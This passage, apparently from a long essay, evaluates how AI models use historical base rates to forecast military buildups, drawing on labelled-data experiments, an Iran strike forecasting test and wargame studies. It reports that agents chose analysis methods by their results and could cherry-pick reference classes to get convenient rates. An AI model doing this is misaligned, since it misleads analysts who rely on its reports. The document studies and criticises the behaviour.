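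A subtler problem is that an agent can search for cases that give a convenient rate. It can restrict the count to neighbors, autocracies, territorial disputes or the years since 1991, and each restriction is easy to defend. If the true attack rate is 20% everywhere and the agent tries ten separate groups of 20 cases, there is a 60% chance that at least one group will have a rate of 35% or more. An auditor who sees only the final query would find nothing wrong with it. The analyst should choose the query before seeing any outcomes and have the agent log every query it runs.

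Counting and stating also work well together. An agent can run the count once, a human can check the list of cases against the written histories, and the analyst can then put the result into later prompts.

### A briefing entry for one buildup

The following entry covers the Russian buildup of early December 2021. It uses some counts that researchers published only later, so it illustrates the format but doesn't show what an analyst could have known at the time.

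| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Move | 70,000 to 90,000 Russian troops near Ukraine |
| Outcome and time window | Russian forces attack territory held by the Ukrainian government within six months |
| Class A | Crises since 1945 that began with a nonviolent military move: 19% reached serious clashes or war, by either side, before the crisis ended. Number of crises: missing, to be counted from the ICB data |
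| Class B | Confrontations between strategic rivals after a mutual buildup: 20 of 95 (21%) killed at least 1,000 people. Relevant only if both states had been arming |
| Class C | Putin's probable decisions on whether to send troops abroad: 3 of 7 (43%) led to an intervention of some size |
| Sources | A: Rao, from the ICB data. B: the 2025 count of strategic rivals. C: Saradzhyan, as summarized by Russia Matters |
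| Known omissions | A leaves out buildups that alarmed nobody, and surprise attacks without a visible buildup. B counts large wars once for each pair of rivals. C has seven cases and one decision-maker. None of the three uses a six-month limit |
| Already counted | A: the alarming troop movement. B: the rivalry and the arming on both sides. C: Putin's record of interventions |
| Not yet counted | The unusual size of the force, its supplies, and the progress of talks |

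The reasons for including these items do not all have the same support.

| Item | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts with denominators | A rate from 95 cases should move less with new evidence than a rate from 7 | Experiments with coin tosses, in which some models weighted earlier counts properly once they reasoned first |
| Rival classes | No single class is the right one, and the spread shows how much depends on the choice | Argument |
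| Outcome and time window | A rate for interventions of any size is too high for a full invasion, and a longer window catches more attacks | Argument |
| Source | Another person can repeat the count | Argument |
| Known omissions | Missing peaceful buildups make attacks look more common | Argument |
| Already and not yet counted | Counting the troops twice raised an earlier example from 48% to 65% | Argument from arithmetic, with some support from Murphy's experiment |

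The experimental support, where it exists, is indirect. Coin tosses have no disputed reference class, and Murphy had to shrink the evidence because search results overlapped with one another, not with a base rate. In the closest experiment to a test of rival reference classes, the prompt that asked for multiple classes barely changed accuracy. But the models in that experiment had to come up with the classes and rates themselves, whereas the entry supplies both.

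The entry gives no average of the three rates because they measure different outcomes. The analyst should ask the model which class it started from and what probability it gives the outcome in the second row. If the model started from Class C, a reader can then see that the forecast depends on seven decisions by one man.

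## Whether historical data changes a model's reading of a particular buildup

In Yang's experiment with 843 synthetic records, AI agents that received the same file of past wars, expert opinions and simulation results gave different forecasts when the file named different countries. A model's existing view of the countries may also change how it uses a count of past cases.

### The same numbers for Taiwan and Cyprus

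Yang gave four agents (GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) identical numbers under three labels: China attacking Taiwan in 2028, Turkey attacking Cyprus, and an unnamed State A attacking an island called State B. The agents had to estimate the chance of *decisive success*, meaning the attacker would achieve its main objectives and hold on to them despite the defender's mobilization and any outside help.

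The file contained 31 historical analogs, 76 expert assessments and 736 runs of a military simulation. Each historical record stated whether the attacker had succeeded, while the experts and the simulations gave probabilities. Yang built the data so that the true chance of success was always 58%. The correct answer under every label was therefore that success was more likely than not. Each agent analyzed each of the file's ten versions five times under each label, for a total of 600 analyses.

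The agents had to decide how much weight to give each source, and that choice could change the answer. Suppose the attacker succeeded in 14 of the 31 historical cases (45%), and take invented averages of 52% for the experts and 64% for the simulations. An agent that counts every record equally gets 62%, because simulations make up 87% of the file. If it gives the three sources equal weight, it gets 54%. If it leaves out the simulations and averages the other two, it gets 49% and answers no. An analyst could defend any of these choices, so a label could change the answer even when the arithmetic is correct.

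Before the experiment, Yang asked each agent 162 times, varying the wording and order, whether a Turkish success against Cyprus or a Chinese success against Taiwan was more likely. All four agents rated the Turkish success as more likely. Their later estimates from the file were also higher for Cyprus than for Taiwan, with the unnamed states in between. These gaps were smaller than those in a medical version of the experiment. Yang gave exact figures for the medical gaps but published the geopolitical ones only as a chart.

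GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception. It had rated the unnamed attacker, not China, as the least likely to succeed, and its yes-or-no answers about the file showed no effect of the label. Yang read its reasoning and found that it often set a rule for the analysis and kept to it regardless of the intermediate results.

The agents were asked whether an attack would succeed, not whether anyone intended one. A model could give Turkey a 90% chance of defeating Cyprus and a 1% chance of trying. A government that expects to win has more reason to attack, but most of the forecasters who doubted in 2022 that Russia would invade correctly expected an invasion to go badly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how these agents would judge a warning of attack, though it does show that a country's name can change what an agent concludes from the same historical cases.

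### A reasonable prior that the user cannot see

If an agent has good reason to think that Taiwan is harder to invade than the file suggests, Bayes' rule requires a lower estimate for Taiwan than for an unnamed island. The same evidence should move both estimates by the same amount in log-odds, so the log-odds gap between them should not change.

Yang's pairwise questions cannot show whether the gap was the right size, because the answers reveal the order of an agent's beliefs and how consistent they are, but not how far apart they are. An agent that puts one claim at 51% and another at 50% could pick the first every time, and so could an agent that puts them at 90% and 10%. An agent that lowered China's chances because the United States might intervene could also be double counting, since the file already had columns for how soon outside help would arrive and how strong it would be.

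Even a correct prior can mislead a user who does not know about it. Suppose an official and an agent both start from a 20% chance of attack, and the evidence in a file is twice as probable if an attack is coming as if it is not. The agent correctly reports 33%. If the official assumes that the agent started from even odds, a figure below 50% looks like evidence against an attack. Applying that supposed evidence to their own 20%, the official would lower the estimate to 11%, when the actual evidence should have raised it to 33%.

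Yang adds that a user who expects the agent to have a prior may still be wrong about what it is. Asking for the agent's starting probability along with its answer would help with both problems, provided the agent used the number it reports.

### What tighter instructions achieved

In the medical version, the agents analyzed 20,000 invented patient records to find out whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was labeled COVID-19 vaccination, alcohol or "Exposure X", and in the data it was harmful. An agent could make the harm look smaller or disappear by adjusting for doctor's visits and medication recorded after the exposure, which is an error because the exposure may have caused both. Claude found harm 84 percentage points more often when the label was alcohol than when it was vaccination. The gap was 70 points for Gemini and 88 for GLM.

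A prior about vaccines could explain some of that gap, but the agents also seem to have switched methods based on the results. After running the correct analysis, Claude ran about one more command on average when the exposure was labeled alcohol and 4.5 when it was labeled vaccination. It preferred the faulty analysis in 6% of the alcohol runs and 66% of the vaccination runs. Yang then built a second set of data in which the exposure was harmless and the same error made it look harmful. With this data, Gemini and GLM preferred the faulty analysis only for alcohol, in 12% and 20% of runs respectively. Beliefs about vaccines and alcohol might justify analyzing them differently, but they don't justify choosing a method based on its result.

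Yang calls this motivated reasoning and found weaker signs of it in the geopolitical task. An agent that reasoned this way while counting historical cases itself could keep narrowing the reference class until the rate matched its expectations.

Yang tested whether clearer instructions would help by giving GLM-5.2 the harmful data again with two changes to the task. The right answer was always that the exposure caused harm.

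| Instructions | Found harm from vaccination | Found harm from alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 100% |
| Named the exact effect to estimate | 28% | 100% |
| Also marked which measurements came after the exposure | 46% | 100% |

The gap fell from 88 points to 54, but GLM still gave the wrong answer about vaccination more than half the time. Applying the same approach to a military buildup would mean specifying the outcome, the reference class and the weight of each source before the agent opens the file. Yang did not try this on the geopolitical data, and tested only one agent.

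### Five models and the American buildup near Iran

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li and colleagues tested models on a real buildup whose outcome was not in their training data. For 27 February 2026, the day before the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, five models received 158 news articles and answered questions about what the United States would do. The first question was whether the United States was likely to strike Iranian territory, and the second was whether it could prioritize sanctions or diplomatic pressure over military action.

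| Model | Chance of US strikes | Chance of prioritizing sanctions or diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 75% | 65% |

Li and colleagues published scores for how close each answer came to the outcome. The strike column repeats those scores, because the strikes happened. The last column assumes that they treated "no" as the right answer to the second question, which fits their description of the replies.

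The models all rated strikes as likely but differed on the purpose of the force. Claude described it as preparation, GPT-5.4 as leverage, and Gemini as one or the other depending on the question.

For every model, the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, from 126% for Claude and Kimi to 140% for Qwen and Gemini. These totals may still be consistent, because neither question had a deadline and a government can put diplomacy first in March and attack in April. An analyst could not tell which reading of the buildup a model's answers supported without knowing what period they covered.

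When Li and colleagues asked a third question, how the conflict was most likely to be resolved, the answers moved further towards leverage. Before the strikes, all the models predicted a fairly quick settlement and treated the buildup mainly as coercive diplomacy, although the same models had estimated the chance of strikes at 75% or more from the same articles. Asking about resolution encourages a model to describe negotiations, while asking about strikes encourages it to describe war, so a warning analyst should ask for the probabilities of all the readings at once.

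None of the models received a base rate. If they had started from the 19% for crises that began with a nonviolent military move, they would have needed evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 13 to reach 75%, and about 38 to reach 90%. The 19% is only a rough comparison, because it covers serious clashes started by either side. Ratios that high are possible, since the articles described the largest American force in the region since 2003 and a deadline set by President Trump. But the articles also quoted a source who put the chance of military action at 90%, and the models may have stayed close to that number. The probability they started from cannot be determined from their answers.

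The models did discuss one precedent, the US bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which Iran answered weakly and with advance warning. At the next point in the timeline, 28 February, Claude and Gemini argued that that response was no longer a good guide, because Iran had already survived one attack and had less to fear from another. Li and colleagues count this as overcoming historical bias. The war did spread, so the models were right, but a model that habitually dismissed precedents would have made much the same argument.

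Li and colleagues tested only one case, so a model that predicted war in every crisis would have scored best on the strike question. They also asked each model each question only once, so their results don't show how much the answers would vary if the questions were repeated.

The information probably also included later events, which they had meant to exclude. Claude's published answer to a question for 28 February names Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's new supreme leader, but their own timeline dates his appointment to 3 March. News sites sometimes update an article under its original date, which could be how later events got in. The published answers for 27 February show no sign of this, but it is a reason to treat them with some caution.

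### What models do in simulated crises

Besides forecasts, which show how a model reads a buildup, researchers can use simulated crises to see how it responds. In a wargame by Rivera and colleagues, each model played eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all the models were prone to arms races. These arms races don't show that the models mistook defensive arming for plans to attack, because a player who thinks a rival is arming in self-defense may still buy weapons in case that is wrong. But a government that followed such a model's advice would turn a unilateral buildup into a mutual one, and disputes after mutual buildups have more often become wars.

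Elbaum and Panter reran the game with Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, to see what would make it less aggressive. They tried adding a summary, at most 50 words long, of a RAND review of escalation research. The summary included the points that adversaries may find offensive capabilities threatening and may misinterpret what they see. In two other variations, they had the model write private notes before acting, either on balancing its goals against the risks or on de-escalation. They also tried lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

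| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.37 | – |
| Research summary added | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Notes on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Lowest temperature | 3.33 | −48% |
| Notes on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Background knowledge from research had much less effect than an instruction to think about a particular goal. With only ten games per version, the 8% could be chance. The summary contained general principles but no frequencies, so a base rate might do better or worse. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, because a model that has just written about de-escalation would probably act more calmly even on the day before a real attack.

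In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) tried to compare the behavior of models with history. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. Each game had five rounds, and in each round every player chose one of eight actions. Adl and Williams counted four of these as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threats to leave an alliance.

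The paper matches the eight actions to categories in the ICB data and compares the models with decision-makers in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. It describes this comparison in two sentences and gives no frequencies, so readers cannot tell whether the models escalated more or less often than real governments did.

Such a comparison would be easy to get wrong, because the two sources count different things. In the basic version of the game, 10.7% of the models' actions were escalatory, whereas the 19% figure is the share of crises that reached serious clashes after a nonviolent military move. Each game contained 30 actions, so if each action had an independent 10.7% chance of being escalatory, 97% of games would include at least one. The games also could not end in an attack, because attacking was not among the eight actions. The closest option, military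 posturing, covers threats and buildups, which are what a warning analyst starts from.

The exact rates are also doubtful because of problems in the data. Of the 2,572 games in English, 317 came from a stand-in program instead of the models, and the number of actions in the main analysis shows that it included those games. When a call to a model failed, the software recorded a cooperative offer.

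The differences between versions of the game are more informative. When the prompt presented an American takeover of Greenland as a real possibility, the share of escalatory actions rose from 10.7% to 28.6%. When it stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, the share was 10.9%. All eight models became more escalatory under the takeover prompt, with Claude Opus 4.7 changing the least and Kimi K2.6 the most. A sentence about how often countries attack could have a similar effect. A model told that 60% of such buildups ended in war may become more aggressive because the prompt sounds like a war story, not because it used the number.

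Adl and Williams acknowledge that they had no human players to compare with the models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) describes a design with human players, in which six models received the same reading material and options as students who had taken part in four geopolitical simulations, including one about Greenland and one about the Middle East. Adl and Williams report that models and humans agreed less in the Arctic scenario than in the others. Because the human players were students, even close agreement would not have shown that the models respond to a buildup as governments would.

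*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) recorded models' judgments as well as their actions in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. With these records, a reader can distinguish a model that escalated because it expected an attack from one that saw a chance to win, which would not be possible from the actions alone.

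Deadlines had a large effect on who won Payne's games. Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. An experiment on base rates therefore has to keep the time limit the same in every version.

### An experiment that changes only the base rate

None of these studies gave models different historical rates of attack while keeping the rest of the case the same. A fairly simple experiment could do this. A model would read about a state that has massed 40,000 troops near a disputed border, and the researcher would vary three things.

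- *The stated rate.* The text gives no rate, or says that the state attacked within 90 days in 5, 20 or 60 of 100 past cases of this kind.
- *The names.* The states are either real, such as Belarus and Lithuania, or called State A and State B.
- *The details.* The troops are either digging trenches and laying mines, or bringing up bridging equipment and field hospitals.

This makes 16 versions of each case. The text should also state that the count is accurate, that the past cases closely resemble this one, and that massed troops were one of the criteria for including them. Otherwise a model could reasonably give the rate less weight.

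Raising the base rate from 5% to 20% moves the odds from 1:19 to 1:4, a factor of 4.75, so the model's log-odds should rise by about 1.56. Raising it from 20% to 60% should add about 1.79. These shifts don't depend on how strong the details are as evidence, so the researcher doesn't need to know the true likelihood ratios. The next table shows the right answers if the offensive details have a likelihood ratio of 4 and the defensive details a ratio of one half (both invented).

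| Stated rate | Defensive details | Offensive details |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 17% |
| 20% | 11% | 50% |
| 60% | 43% | 86% |

Suppose a model answers 17% and then 30% in the first two rows of the last column. Its log-odds have risen by about 0.74, less than half the correct shift of 1.56. A second model that answers 50% and then 80% has made almost the full shift, but both of its answers are far too high. The second model is using the base rate properly but giving too much weight to the bridging equipment.

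The version without a rate shows what rate a model assumes when it isn't given one. If its answer to the offensive details is 80% with no rate and 50% with a stated rate of 20%, the two answers differ by 1.39 in log-odds. If the model uses stated rates fully, the rate it assumed was 1.39 higher in log-odds than 20%, which makes it 50%.

Real names may legitimately change the level of the answers, since a model has information about Belarus that it cannot have about State A. They should not change how far the answers shift between 5% and 20%, because every version of the text describes the count as reliable. If the shift shrinks when the names appear, the model is giving the history less weight because of what it has learned about the countries. Swapping the roles, so that Lithuania masses troops near Belarus, would also be useful. A model that called trenches defensive on one side of the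 border and suspicious on the other would be making the mistake that Jervis described in governments.

The researcher also needs a control for anchoring. In a few extra versions, the 5, 20 or 60 could describe something irrelevant, such as the percentage of soldiers from the capital. If the answers still rise with the number, anchoring explains part of the apparent response to the base rate.

Each model would answer three questions: how likely an attack is within 90 days, what the state intends, and what the other side should do. For intent, it would divide 100% among training, attack, bluff, deterrence and defense, which avoids the problem that separate questions caused in the Iran study. The chance of an attack can reasonably be higher than the share the model gives to a planned attack, because a state that is bluffing may end up fighting if its rival refuses to give way.

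The model's choice of action needs the most careful interpretation, because it can stay the same even when the base rate changes the model's probability of attack. Suppose the model can recommend calling up reserves, at a cost of 10, to avert a loss of 100 if an attack comes. By the cost–loss rule, it should recommend the call-up whenever the probability is above 10%. With the defensive details, raising the base rate from 5% to 20% raises the probability from 3% to 11%, so the right recommendation changes. With the offensive details, the probability rises from 17% to 50%, so the model should recommend the call-up in both cases. A researcher who recorded only actions could easily think that a model that did so had ignored the base rate, even though it may have used it.

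Asking for a probability first may also change the action that follows, so half of the runs should ask about the action first.

Fifty border scenarios, each in all 16 versions, would take 800 runs per model, plus the controls. If the shift between 5% and 20% varies across scenarios with a standard deviation of 1, the average over 50 scenarios would be accurate to within about 0.28, enough to distinguish a full shift of 1.56 from half that.

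This would measure whether a model uses a base rate. Testing whether the rate makes its forecasts of real buildups more accurate would take far more cases. If a rate improved the Brier score by 0.02 on average, and the improvement varied between cases with a standard deviation of 0.15, researchers would need more than 200 independent buildups to be reasonably sure that the improvement was not due to chance. The ICB data contain 512 crises in a century, only some of which began with a buildup, and the outcomes of most of them are already in models' training data.
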